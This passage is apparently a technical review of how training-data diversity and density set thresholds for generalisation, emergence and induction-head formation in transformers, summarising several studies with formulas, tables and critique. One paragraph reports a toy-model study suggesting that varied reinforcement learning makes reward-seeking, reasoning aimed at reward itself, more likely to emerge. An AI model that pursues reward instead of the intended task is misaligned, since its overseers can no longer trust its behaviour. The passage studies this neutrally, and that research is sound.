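Here ΔL is the memorising predictor's advantage in training loss, and ΔC is its additional complexity, estimated by compressing each predictor's code and data. The numbers γ and α, and a power applied to the complexities, come from fitting the formula to trained networks.

The formula resembles the free energy of singular learning theory, where extra data can also justify a more complex solution. At first the simpler, generalising predictor dominates. Evidence for the memorising predictor then builds up, and the odds become even at

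t* = (ΔC/γΔL)^(1/(1−α))

More tasks make the memorising predictor more complex and reduce its advantage in loss, so t* grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks. With α = 0.5, for example, doubling ΔC/ΔL quadruples t*.

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on regression, on a version of the item-label task, and on estimating the contents of an urn from a sequence of draws. The predicted odds correlated at 0.98 or more with the networks' measured position between the two predictors. In three classification conditions, the researchers had to multiply the estimated size of the generalising predictor's code by five to match the observed preference for memorising. The formula describes only the networks' outputs, not which circuit is growing or why, so it is compatible with a race between circuits.

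Wurgaft and colleagues dispute that the threshold found by Raventós and colleagues is permanent. In their regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the network was approaching both predictors, but the memorising one faster. They conclude that networks trained on many tasks would probably also memorise if training lasted long enough.

The evidence for this is weak. The networks were still approaching ridge regression when training ended, and 512 tasks is well below the thresholds of 2,048 or more that Raventós and colleagues reported, although the set-ups differ. Some runs also levelled off before full memorisation. The formula allows generalisation to last indefinitely if the two predictors become so similar that ΔL approaches zero. The experiments do show that a network can generalise throughout a run of ordinary length without reaching a permanent threshold.

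### One task per input dimension

In a network too simple to store a list of tasks, the threshold is far lower and can be calculated. In *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025) studied regression with a single attention layer that has no softmax and no MLP. They reduced the layer to a matrix of about d² trainable numbers, where d is the length of each input vector. They then calculated the matrix that best fits the training data, so learning speed doesn't affect the result.

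With k training tasks, long lists of examples and many training sequences, the difference between the error on new tasks and the error on training tasks is proportional to

1 − k/d

when k is less than d, and zero when k is greater. The transition therefore comes at one task per input dimension. Fewer than d task vectors can't cover all d directions, so part of a new task can lie in directions that never affected the training targets. The transition is sharp only in this limit. With shorter lists, the difference shrinks smoothly, in proportion to d/k once there are many tasks.

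The full transformers trained by Raventós and colleagues needed far more tasks, but their thresholds also grew roughly in proportion to the dimension.

| Input dimension | Linear attention | Full transformer, approximate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 tasks | 16,000 tasks |
| 16 | 16 tasks | 33,000 tasks |
| 32 | 32 tasks | 66,000 tasks |

The full transformer needs about 2,000 tasks per dimension to generalise. Covering every direction isn't enough, probably because the model can store thousands of separate tasks.

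The number of training tasks can also be misleading when the test tasks differ from the training tasks. In *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of linear attention but made some directions more common among the training tasks. When the test tasks lay along the less common directions, adding training tasks could increase the error.

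### Separate thresholds for forming and keeping the circuit

Learning speed and capacity can both matter in the same network. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on sequences from K Markov chains, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. Each chain had ten states and its own probabilities of moving between them.

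The network first predicted from how often each state occurred in the sequence. It then either identified the chain and recalled its stored table, or formed an induction head that looked up which states had followed earlier occurrences of the current one. The induction head also works on new chains.

Below about 94 chains, the network memorised the chains and never formed an induction head. Above that number, the induction head formed before memorisation, after a delay that didn't depend on K. Near the threshold, runs with different random seeds again split into two groups.

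Gibson and colleagues tested whether the race determined the threshold by changing the speed of each side. They reduced the gradient on previous-state attention, which slowed the induction head without changing what the network could represent, and the threshold roughly doubled. They also sped up memorisation by giving a later MLP the identity of the chain that had produced the sequence, and the threshold rose about tenfold. These interventions are more direct evidence for a race than a matching exponent is.

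In a careful calculation, weak but systematic correlations in the sequences give each of the induction head's two parts, attention to the previous state and matching in the second layer, a small push in the right direction, much as uneven labels do in the item-label task. A rough calculation misses this effect and suggests that neither part could start alone, because each helps only if the other is present. When Gibson and colleagues removed the correlation that drives previous-state attention in a simplified transformer, the strength of that attention grew with the square of time instead of in proportion to time, as expected if the matching part had to develop first.

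With more than 94 chains, the induction head may still give way to memorisation. The time this took grew rapidly with K, roughly as

1/(7,000 − K)²

so it would be 25 times longer with 6,300 chains than with 3,500. Gibson and colleagues infer a second threshold near 7,000 chains, above which the induction head would last indefinitely. They attribute it to limited capacity. In a reduced model of the memorising circuit, removing one hidden layer from the MLP that recalls the tables lowered the corresponding threshold tenfold.

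The estimate of 7,000 is an extrapolation, since no finite run can show that a circuit will last forever. A separate extrapolation, from the fraction of chains the network memorised, gave about 5,000. It is also hard to tell whether the wait becomes infinite at a definite K or, as Wurgaft and colleagues predict, just keeps growing faster than K.

The earlier results fit together better if there are two thresholds. Nguyen and Reddy measured whether a circuit forms, which learning speed determines. Raventós and colleagues measured whether more training strengthens or weakens generalisation, which is closer to measuring whether the circuit lasts. Capacity would explain why their larger model needed about eight times as many tasks as the smaller one. Wurgaft and colleagues also found that wider MLPs needed more tasks before they favoured the generalising predictor. Larger networks can therefore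 need more diverse data for this kind of in-context learning, whereas in modular addition wider networks needed fewer examples to generalise.

### Task diversity in reinforcement learning

Task diversity may also affect which strategies a model learns in reinforcement learning, where training rewards some of the model's outputs. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to compare reward-seeking, which is reasoning aimed at reward itself, with behaviour that earns high reward without considering it. The paper hypothesises that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the toy model, reward-seeking can start out rarer than the other behaviour and still come to dominate if training is diverse enough. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that the model already produces at least occasionally, so the starting probability of a general strategy matters, and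 every environment where the strategy works can reinforce it. In the item-label task, by contrast, the network has to build the copying circuit from almost nothing, and extra items help only by slowing memorisation.

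## Composed skills in a formal language

More varied data can also help a network directly, by linking separate facts so that it can judge combinations it has never seen. In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2025) studied this in an artificial language and used random graph theory to predict when the ability appears. Data density here means the share of possible noun-property pairs that have appeared in training.

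### The language and its tasks

A random grammar first generates each sentence as a string of word types. Each sentence has a subject, usually with an adjective, followed by a verb phrase. The verb phrase is a description (like "is tall") 40% of the time, an action involving an object (like "walked to the building") 40% of the time, and two verb phrases joined by a conjunction 20% of the time. A program then fills in the words, which are arbitrary codes such as "subj5", so the words themselves give the network no information about their meaning.

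Further rules, called type constraints, limit which words may occur together. The language has 900 entities (the nouns) and 18,000 properties, split evenly into ten classes of 90 entities and 1,800 properties each. A property is valid for every entity in its class and for no others. In the English analogy, a man can be tall but a telephone can't. During training, each entity appears with only 270 (15%) of its class's properties. The other 85% are also valid, but the network can identify them as valid only if it has learned the class. Separate rules govern which entities can perform or undergo each action.

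Lubana and colleagues trained a small two-layer transformer on three tasks: writing sentences freely (80% of the data), unscrambling sentences (10%), and writing sentences that contained given words (10%). Each training step used 128 new sentences, so sentences almost never repeated.

| Training steps | What the network learns | Effect on the other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| About 100 | Grammar | Unscrambling starts to put more single words in the right place |
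| About 1,000 | Rules for actions, from near zero to near perfect | Soon afterwards, both tasks improve suddenly, mainly on sentences about actions |
| About 10,000 | Rules for descriptions, which had stayed just above the 10% expected by chance | After a slight delay, both tasks improve on descriptions |

In the last phase, accuracy on the rules for descriptions rose roughly with the logarithm of training time and reached 30–35%. The loss on individual tasks also dropped at the phase boundaries, so an all-or-nothing score can't explain the jumps.

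Lubana and colleagues define emergence by three conditions: performance on a task improves discontinuously, several tasks improve at the same time, and the improvement coincides with learning some regularity in the data. This definition is stricter than calling any jump on a benchmark emergent, but it doesn't require a known change inside the network. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) describes the older meaning from complexity science, in which a few higher-level variables can replace a detailed account of the mechanism. The formal-language experiment does not identify such variables inside the transformer.

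Whether the last phase is generalisation matters for the theory. Lubana and colleagues argue that memorised pairs could give only 15–20% accuracy. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the network chooses the pairs itself in free writing, so a network that only repeated memorised pairs would also pass the check. An earlier version of the paper, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), contains better evidence. The network assigned almost the same probability to valid sentences, including those with pairs kept out of training, as to sentences built from training pairs. It assigned a much lower probability to sentences that broke the type constraints.

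### When separate facts join into one cluster

If a network has read that storks wade, that storks nest on roofs, and that herons wade, the shared property links herons to storks and suggests that herons might nest on roofs too. A graph can represent this with a dot for each entity and each property, and a line (an edge) between each entity and property that have appeared together. The graph is bipartite because edges only connect entities to properties. A cluster is a set of dots connected by paths of edges, and the theory assumes that the network can accept an unseen pair when both members are in the same cluster.

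With few edges, the graph consists of many tiny clusters. As random edges accumulate past a critical density, one cluster starts to include a sizeable part of the graph. This change is called percolation.

The critical density follows from counting neighbours. Let the graph have E entities and K properties, and let each possible edge be present with probability p. An entity has on average pK properties, and each of these leads to about pE other entities. One entity therefore leads to about

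p²EK

new entities in two steps. If this number is below 1, the chain of connections soon dies out. If it is above 1, the chain can keep growing until it covers a large part of the graph. The critical density is where it equals 1:

p = 1/√(EK)

At that density the graph has p × EK = √(EK) edges.

For 900 entities and 18,000 properties, √(EK) is about 4,025, so the critical density is one in 4,025 possible pairs, or 0.025%, which is about 4,025 pairs. The ten classes don't share any edges, so each percolates separately. A single class has 90 entities and 1,800 properties, so its critical density is 0.25%, or about 402 pairs, and the ten classes together also need about 4,025 pairs.

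Just above the critical density, the big cluster is still small. For a large random graph with 20 properties per entity, the standard equations give the following sizes.

| Edges, relative to the critical number | Entities in the largest cluster | Properties in the largest cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | About 0% | About 0% |
| 1.1 | 28% | 7% |
| 1.5 | 79% | 23% |
| 2 | 96% | 35% |
| 5 | 100% | 67% |

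The cluster grows continuously from zero, so the transition is second-order. Properties join late because there are so many that most have no edges near the critical density.

A network that trains on a fixed set of pairs below the critical density would never form the large cluster, however long it trained. In the experiment, the permitted pairs make up 15% of each class, which is 60 times the critical density, so the network will pass the threshold as it reads more sentences. A lower density of pairs per sentence would only delay that point. The suddenness comes from the connectivity of the data, and the theory includes no self-reinforcement between parts of a circuit.

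### Predicted and measured shifts

Each training step adds about the same number of new pairs at first, so the theory predicts an emergence point proportional to √(EK). If the number of properties doubles, the required share of pairs falls, but the required number of pairs and the number of training steps before emergence both rise by a factor of about 1.4.

Lubana and colleagues varied the number of properties, K, from 14,800 to 38,800. They replotted the learning curves with training time divided by various powers of K, and looked for the power that made the curves turn upwards at the same point.

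| Ability | Predicted power of K | Measured power of K | Implied delay over the whole range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar and rules for actions | 0 | About 0 | None |
| Rules for descriptions, in free writing | 0.5 | About 0.5 | 1.6 times |
| Unscrambling descriptions, 900 entities | None derived | 1.5 | 4.2 times |
| Unscrambling descriptions, 1,800 entities | None derived | About 2 | 6.9 times |

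The power of 0.5 also held with 1,800 entities and with two classes instead of ten. But the match is loose, since the researchers judged it by eye over a 2.6-fold range, and for one measure their first plots were consistent with any power between 0.5 and 1. They fitted the turning point directly only for unscrambling, where they got 1.4, which they cannot explain. The reported powers all concern properties, although the formula predicts the same for entities.

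The theory also gets the timing wrong. About a quarter of the sentences are descriptions, so the network receives some 32 pairs per step and passes the threshold of 4,025 pairs within about 130 steps. Accuracy on descriptions began its second rise at around 10,000 steps. Perhaps a pair must appear several times before it counts as an edge. Lubana and colleagues assume at least four appearances when they estimate what memorisation could achieve. If every permitted pair is equally likely, enough pairs have appeared four times after roughly 7,300 steps, which is much closer. But then doubling the number of properties should lengthen the wait 1.8 times. The observed figure is 1.4, which is what counting single appearances predicts.

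An earlier workshop paper, *The Concept Percolation Hypothesis* (Lubana et al., 2024), called the theory qualitative. That description still seems fair for everything except the power of 0.5.

### The graph and the network's circuits

The graph describes the training data. Its edges record which pairs the network has seen, and the theory assumes that the network has learned each pair and can follow paths of any length between them. Lubana and colleagues did not look for the clusters in the weights. They explain that they had no efficient way to measure whether a word belonged to the largest cluster inside the network, so they used accuracy and probability instead.

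The researchers' closest evidence for a mechanism was a set of average attention patterns at five points in training. Attention first concentrated on particular words at around step 1,000, when the model had learned the grammar. After step 30,000, the positions of the linking verb and the descriptor attended much more to the subject, which a circuit for choosing a valid descriptor would need to do. The researchers didn't disable the attention heads involved or trace how the network represents a class, so the experiment doesn't identify the circuit or show that it forms when the graph percolates.

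*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states as a general rule that a capability appears if and only if a graph of learned regularities percolates. Evidence from one small language doesn't support a rule that broad, and results on a related task suggest that a connected graph is not enough for the capability to appear.

### Connections need more than one piece of evidence

In *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on a task with a hidden intermediate step. Each input has three symbols. One random function turns the first two into a hidden symbol, and another turns the hidden symbol and the third input symbol into the answer. The training data contain only inputs and answers. If two different opening pairs of symbols give the same answer when followed by the same third symbol, that is evidence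 that the pairs are interchangeable, and the network can use it to answer inputs that weren't in the training data.

Chang and colleagues built a graph in which such substitutions connect one input to another. With 50 symbols, 5,000 training examples were enough to connect every test input to a training input, if one shared third symbol counted as enough evidence for a substitution. But the networks failed on the test inputs until the training set reached about 20,000 examples, when accuracy jumped. In a run with 10,000 examples, the network learned to answer test inputs correctly much sooner when more shared symbols supported them.

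They also proved how the required number of examples grows with the number of symbols n. If the learner needs k shared symbols before it treats two pairs as interchangeable, the requirement grows as

n^(2.5 − 0.5/k)

apart from logarithmic factors. This gives a power of 2 for k = 1 and 2.25 for k = 2. The measured power was 2.26, so two shared symbols would fit well. It stayed the same in GPT-2 models from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters, which suggests that in this task the data determine how the threshold grows and model size matters little.

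These experiments also partly link the graph to the circuit. Opening pairs with the same hidden symbol had similar internal vectors, which formed tighter clusters when the training data contained more evidence that the pairs were interchangeable. Causal tracing, which tests how changing internal activations affects the output, confirmed that the network used these clusters.

The approach stopped working when the second input symbol also affected the answer directly. Two opening pairs with the same hidden symbol are then interchangeable only if their second symbols match. Networks still failed after ordinary training on 50,000 of about 61,000 possible combinations. One reached 96% accuracy after 36,000 passes over the data, but it had formed a separate cluster for each value of the second symbol.

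In simpler networks, a single new fact can be enough for a composed skill to form. Rydel (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning*, trained linear networks that place entities at points in space and represent each relation as a fixed displacement. The training facts left one rule for combining relations undetermined. Rydel then continued training from the same weights, adding one linking fact in some runs but not in others. After 2,000 more passes over the data, the networks given the link got 77% to 100% of the withheld combinations right, depending on depth, compared with 3% to 11% for those without it. This is direct evidence that missing links in the data, rather than too little training, can hold an ability back. But these networks have addition of displacements built in, which may be why they don't need repeated evidence.

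### Density in natural data

Lubana and colleagues left a test on real language models to future work and suggested using the Pythia checkpoints. None of the later studies described here measures the entity-property graph of a natural corpus or checks whether an ability appears when that graph becomes connected.

The closest measurement for text comes from *Grokking in the Wild* (Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci, 2025), which used 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of Wikipedia-based questions that require combining several facts. The ratio of inferred facts, which follow from combining others, to directly stated ones was about 0.5, while earlier synthetic experiments had needed about 3.6 for even slow generalisation. A small transformer trained on the original comparison questions showed no late jump in accuracy on questions that used facts in new ways.

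Abramov and colleagues then generated extra facts and questions. With a ratio of 8, accuracy on new comparison questions, such as whether two places are in the same country, rose from 59% to 96%. With a ratio of 6.25, accuracy on questions that chain two relations rose only from 3% to 7%, so the ratio alone doesn't determine success. For comparison questions, the additions also raised the number of directly stated facts from 120 to 1,000, so the experiment doesn't isolate the ratio's effect. The ratio of 0.5 describes a benchmark assembled from Wikipedia, which may differ a lot from Wikipedia's own text.

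Image models provide evidence on pairs in real training data. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) found that CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, was more accurate on pairs of concepts that occur together more often than their separate frequencies would predict. The correlation is strong but does not establish a threshold. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) found that a greater number of distinct combinations helped models generalise to new ones, whereas more images of the same combinations were not enough. A graph account would predict this, since repeating a pair adds no edge.

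Applying the formula to natural text would also require a correction for uneven word frequencies. *Diagnosis as Percolation on an Evidence Graph* (2026) gives the general criterion for a graph that links causes to findings. A large cluster exists when the product of two ratios, one for each side of the graph, exceeds 1. Each ratio is the average of k(k − 1) divided by the average of k, where k is a node's number of edges. A few very common words raise the average of k(k − 1) steeply, so a natural corpus could connect at a far lower density than 1/√(EK). Its rare words could remain outside the main cluster even at much higher densities.

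## Repeated word pairs and induction heads in language models

In the formal language, it mattered which pairs had occurred together anywhere in the training data, whereas induction heads depend on pairs that recur within one text. Copying helps if one story mentions "Ada Kovacs" ten times, but not if ten stories mention her once each. Data density here therefore means how often earlier tokens recur within a text and how often the same token follows them.

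### An early and abrupt change

The prefix-matching score puts a number on the repeated-token test for induction heads. Over the second copy of n random tokens, it averages the head's attention to the token that followed each one's first occurrence:

score = (1/n) × sum over i = n + 1 to 2n of [attention from position i to position i − n + 1]

With n = 50, a head that attends evenly to everything it can read scores about 0.014, and a perfect induction head scores 1.

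Olsson and colleagues tracked this score during the training of language models of many sizes. In models with two or more layers, it rose abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. The models also became much better at using context during this period. The gap in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, meaning that the model typically gives the later token about 1.5 times the probability of the earlier one. The gap then stayed near 0.4 for the rest of training in models of every size. The training loss curve had a small bump during the same period and nowhere else.

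The changes in individual predictions were consistent with copying. The models got better at predicting sequences that had already occurred in the text and worse at predicting what followed a repeated token when the continuation was new. For example, after "Mrs" had appeared twice with one surname, a model became worse at predicting a different surname after the third "Mrs".

For large models, the evidence linking induction heads to in-context learning is only that the two appear at around the same time, and the timing is imprecise because Olsson and colleagues had about 15 snapshots of each model. When they removed the induction heads from small attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning disappeared.

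### Three parts that have to develop together

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) broke the abrupt change into its parts. They trained a two-layer, attention-only transformer to label a handwritten character after being given two labelled examples, one of which was from the same class. They reassigned the labels at random in every sequence, so memorising them did not help. The network soon learned to choose one of the two labels in the sequence, and its accuracy stayed at 50% until induction heads formed.

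They then repeated the training with some of the circuit's steps held in finished form from the start, a method they call clamping.

| Steps held in finished form | Steps left to learn | Training loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | All | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | All the others | Similar plateau and drop |
| Whole first-layer step | Matching and copying | Sharper drop, about 75,000 iterations |
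| Copying | First-layer step and matching | Short plateau, then a drop of about 50,000 iterations |
| First-layer step and copying | Matching | Nearly smooth decline |
| First-layer step and matching | Copying | Smooth decline |

The circuit has three interacting parts: passing on the previous token, matching, and copying the result to the output. The network learns each part quickly and smoothly when the other two are in place. Earlier researchers focused on the first two and assumed that copying was easy.

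A third part can make the plateau much longer. In the two-weight model without decay, the output was ab, and the circuit took about 4.6/c to reach half strength when both weights started at 0.01. If the output is instead the product of three weights, all starting at 0.01, the gradient on each weight is proportional to the product of the other two, which are both small at first, and the time rises to about 99/c. Real networks don't start from such evenly small values, so the factor of 20 is only an illustration.

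Singh and colleagues found that adding more classes of character slowed the learning of matching but not copying, while adding more labels slowed copying but not matching. Either change delayed the whole circuit. They suggest that a larger vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models by making copying harder, but they did not train language models to test this.

The networks also formed more induction heads than the task needed. Removing the strongest one after training lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point. A network with a single working head in its second layer still learned the task, but later than one with all eight. The extra heads seem to speed up formation, but the network can learn the task without them.

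### Predicting the emergence point from batch size and context length

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, looked for a rule that gives the emergence point before training begins. They trained models of 50, 125 and 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of English web text, with many combinations of batch size and context length. They added six public Pythia models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters. For each run they fitted three straight segments to the best head's prefix-matching score and took the first bend as the emergence point. The 35 runs in which heads formed gave

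updates = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

where B is the batch size (the number of sequences in each update) and C is the context length (the number of tokens in each sequence). The numerator is about 574,000.

For a small run with B = 16 and C = 1,024, the two factors in the denominator are 2.79 and 73.5. The formula gives about 2,800 updates of 16,384 tokens each, so the heads begin to form after about 46 million tokens. The Pythia models used B = 1,024 and C = 2,048, which makes the factors 13.0 and 113. That gives about 390 updates of 2.1 million tokens each, or 0.8 billion tokens.

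The Pythia setting needs a seventh of the updates but 18 times the tokens. A larger batch gives a more accurate estimate of the gradient, but each update still moves the weights only one step. Doubling the batch size cuts the number of updates by 23% and raises the number of tokens by 55%. Doubling the context length cuts updates by 35% and raises tokens by 30%. The window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens therefore depends on batch size and context length, and token counts from runs with different batch sizes aren't directly comparable.

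The predicted and observed token counts correlate at r = 0.986, but this overstates how well the formula works. Both counts are the number of updates multiplied by BC, which varies from about 500 to 2 million across the runs. In a harder test, Aoyama and colleagues fitted the formula to 28 runs at a time and predicted the number of updates for the other seven. The formula explained 77% to 93% of the variance, which is still very good for a rule with three fitted numbers.

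They repeated six settings with three random seeds each. The measured values below are converted from averages that the paper gives as logarithms, apparently to base 10.

| Batch size | Context length | Measured updates | Updates from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 20,300 | 15,600 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,700 | 6,600 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 3,200 | 2,800 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 2,900 | 1,800 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 970 | 1,300 |
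| 512 | 1,024 | 810 | 780 |

Changing the random seed made little difference, but the formula's predictions are off by more than a third in some settings. The measured gains from increasing the batch size also shrink when batches are already large. Going from a batch of 128 to 512 saved 16% of the updates, while the formula predicts 40%. Aoyama and colleagues suspect that, at large batch sizes, the gradient estimate is already good enough that more data per update hardly helps. If so, the formula will predict too early a start for batches much larger than the ones they fitted.

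Model size had no detectable effect on the number of updates needed. Adding it to the formula gave it an exponent of −0.003 (p = 0.966). However, the 95% interval runs from −0.130 to 0.125, so the largest models (7 billion parameters) could still need anywhere from about half to nearly twice as many updates as the smallest (50 million). Only the Pythia models were larger than 350 million parameters, and they had one run per size and few saved checkpoints near the emergence point.

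This is compatible with Baherwani and colleagues' finding that small Pythia models learned to continue a repeated string of numbers at scattered times or not at all. They recorded whether a model mastered the task, whereas the emergence point marks only where the rise begins. Their smallest models also had 14 million parameters, while the smallest Pythia model in the formula has 70 million.

Forming induction heads earlier does not always lower the final loss. With a budget of one billion tokens, raising the batch size to 64 made the heads form earlier and lowered the final loss. Beyond 64, the final loss got worse because larger batches left fewer updates. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) measures how long an advantage from pretraining lasts. It compares a small model that started from the weights of a network trained on English with a model trained from scratch. The pretrained model's advantage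 in perplexity (the exponential of the loss) peaked at about 30%, while only that model had induction heads. Most of the advantage disappeared between about 15 and 30 million words, as the model trained from scratch formed its own heads, and it later shrank to about 4%.

### Frequency and reliability

The formula doesn't include repetition, but some repetition is clearly necessary for induction heads to form. Aoyama and colleagues found no induction heads with contexts of 4, 8 or 16 tokens, and more than 95% of passages that short contain no repeated pair. In other runs, they kept batch size and context length fixed and selected passages to vary the share that contained a repeated pair. No heads formed when the share was 30% (a later section covers the minimum share). At higher shares, more repetition made the score rise faster and end higher, but had no statistically significant effect on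 the emergence point.

That measure does not distinguish a passage with one repeated pair from a passage with fifty, so they turned to two finer ones. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the sequence. Reliability is the share of those repeated tokens that are followed by the same token as before. In the ten words "the old dog saw the old cat and the fox", three are repeats ("the" twice and "old" once), so frequency is 0.3. Of those three, only the second "the" is followed by the same word as before, "old", so reliability is one third.

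They generated artificial text from the word-pair statistics of real English, with ten levels of frequency and six of reliability, and trained one model on each of the 60 combinations. A curve fitted to the final prefix-matching scores puts the boundary, where the predicted score is 0.5, at

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

If a tenth of tokens are repeats, the required reliability is 0.156 × 2.39, or 0.37. If half are repeats, it is 0.156 × 1.30, or 0.20. A fivefold increase in frequency therefore compensates for a fall of less than half in reliability. The curve slightly overestimates the first value, since models trained at that frequency already formed induction heads at a reliability of 0.3. No models formed them at a reliability of 0.1, even when 90% of tokens were repeats.

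The fitted score was more than twice as sensitive to reliability as to frequency. Aoyama and colleagues don't explain why, but the loss supplies one reason. Suppose the right continuation would get a probability of 1% without copying. The most a copying head can usefully do is raise that to the true rate, r. The average saving per repeated token is then

r ln(r/0.01) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/0.99)

which is 0.14 at r = 0.1 and 0.78 at r = 0.3. Tripling reliability makes copying more than five times as valuable, while tripling frequency only triples the number of occasions for it. When the old continuation is usually wrong, a head that copies it confidently does harm.

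The text-generation method probably exaggerates the difference. Every completed pair ends in another repeated token, which can begin the next pair, so high reliability produces long copied runs. The paper treats a frequency setting of 0.1 with reliability 0.9 as equal to a frequency setting of 0.9 with reliability 0.1, but as written, the published algorithm produces more than four times as many repeated pairs with the first combination.

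Aoyama and colleagues measured this boundary only in two-layer models with 50 million parameters and a context of 64 tokens, so their experiment doesn't show whether it moves in larger models. They also scored every model after a fixed amount of training, so it is unclear whether the boundary is a strict threshold or would move to lower densities in longer runs. Training did include weight decay, which can produce a strict threshold.

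The threshold also shifts with the kind of text. In a third experiment, Aoyama and colleagues trained models on nine artificial languages. With frequency at 0.1 and reliability at 0.3, induction heads formed for only one language, which combined a few very common words and many rare ones, as natural language does, with groups of words that have similar continuations. With both settings at 0.9, induction heads formed for every language where one word affects the next. For the languages where words were otherwise independent, the prefix-matching score stayed low but other measures of copying were high. Aoyama and colleagues can't explain that mismatch.

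### Why average repetition is a poor guide

The boundary fails for the average of a natural corpus. These are the averages for passages of 64 tokens, the context length in the experiment, with the reliability the formula would require.

| Corpus | Frequency | Reliability | Required reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-100 (web) | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| FineWeb (web) | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Dolma (mixed) | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
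| The Pile (mixed) | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.23 |

Three of the four corpora fall short, CC-100 by a wide margin. Yet Aoyama and colleagues trained their models on CC-100, and those with a context length of 64 did form induction heads.

Real text repeats less evenly than the artificial text did. Names repeat reliably, unlike common words, and some documents consist almost entirely of repetition. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) used influence functions to estimate how much each training example changed the behaviour of individual attention heads in Pythia models. The top 10% of examples accounted for up to half of the total influence on induction heads. Many of these examples were highly repetitive, including XML files, LaTeX, database rows and strings of meaningless characters.

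They tested these estimates by retraining models of 14 to 160 million parameters through the period when the heads form. Removing the most influential examples (at most 10% of the data) delayed or suppressed the heads, and duplicating those examples made the heads form earlier. Removing or duplicating randomly chosen examples had almost no effect. The models' use of context improved or worsened along with the heads, which is better evidence for a causal link than timing alone.

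The heads eventually reached similar strength in both kinds of run, so over this range lower density delayed their formation without producing a threshold. The influential examples were also spread evenly through training. Examples from before or after the transition worked as well as examples from the middle of it, so the sudden rise does not come from a burst of useful data. The score still rose somewhat when the researchers blocked learning from 95% of examples during the window. Chen, Luo and Pan conclude that progress accumulates steadily until the transition occurs, and that repetitive text shortens the time this takes.

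This seems to disagree with the finding that more repetition did not significantly move the emergence point, but that test used only a handful of runs, and they trended towards earlier emergence. It also varied how many passages contained any repeated pair, which is a much weaker change than adding files full of repeated pairs.

### Why longer contexts can speed formation up or slow it down

In the language models, induction heads formed after fewer updates when contexts were longer. In synthetic recall tasks, longer contexts slow learning. Zucchet and colleagues found that associative recall took much longer to learn when the context contained more pairs. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a simplified two-layer transformer that must recall one label after reading N labeled items, and shows that the
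time it takes to learn this grows with N².

The square comes from two weak signals in sequence. As in the equations for sparse attention, the output weights learn first. Uniform attention gives the right label a weight of only about 1/N, so they take a time proportional to N. The second layer must then learn to match items using information from the first layer. Only about 1/N of that information is right, so the second layer's gradient is proportional to 1/N². Once matching works, the first layer has a strong signal and learns quickly. Muşat and colleagues prove this for idealised inputs with only three trainable numbers, and their experiments follow the same law.

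In the recall task, a longer context only adds distractors, because the loss covers one answer per sequence. A language model predicts every token, so a longer context brings more predictions per update, and a larger share of them involve repeated pairs. By the CC-100 averages, a passage of 64 tokens contains about 0.8 repeated pairs and a passage of 1,024 tokens contains about 65, so a passage 16 times longer offers over 80 times as many chances to learn copying.

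Counting the repeated pairs each model saw removes most of the conflict. With a batch size of 16, induction heads emerged after about 21 million tokens at a context length of 64 and about 53 million at 1,024. At the average repetition rates, the short-context model had by then seen roughly 250,000 repeated pairs and the long-context model about 3.3 million. Each pair therefore contributed far less in the long context, which fits retrieval becoming harder as context grows. Some of the reduction must come from averaging more pairs into each update, and these figures can't separate the two effects.

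Aoyama and colleagues tentatively give much the same explanation. In runs with a batch size of 128 and contexts of up to 4,096 tokens, emergence appeared to come later again at the longest contexts. This would be expected if the benefit of extra repetition levels off while retrieval keeps getting harder, but they have not established that the reversal is systematic.

### Onset and completion in billion-parameter models

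The formula predicts that induction heads start to form in Pythia at about 0.8 billion tokens. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, examined three models with about a billion active parameters and found that the circuit was complete much later. Xu counts the circuit as complete when at least three heads attend to the correct earlier token at least 50 times as strongly as they do to other positions on average.

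| Model | First examined checkpoint with three such heads | Previous examined checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 6 billion tokens | 1 billion |
| OLMo 1B | 23 billion tokens | 10 billion |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 20 billion tokens | None |

The two studies date different events. In Pythia 1B, the head that ends up strongest had a ratio of 0.2 at 0.54 billion tokens, 3.9 at 1.07 billion and 172 at 6.3 billion. Its rise began between the first two of these points, and the predicted 0.8 billion falls in that interval. Xu separately found a head with a ratio of 125 at step 1,000, or about 2.1 billion tokens. A strong head therefore existed well before 6 billion, and the date in the table partly reflects a gap between checkpoints. OLMoE's figure is only an upper bound because its first published checkpoint is at 20 billion tokens.

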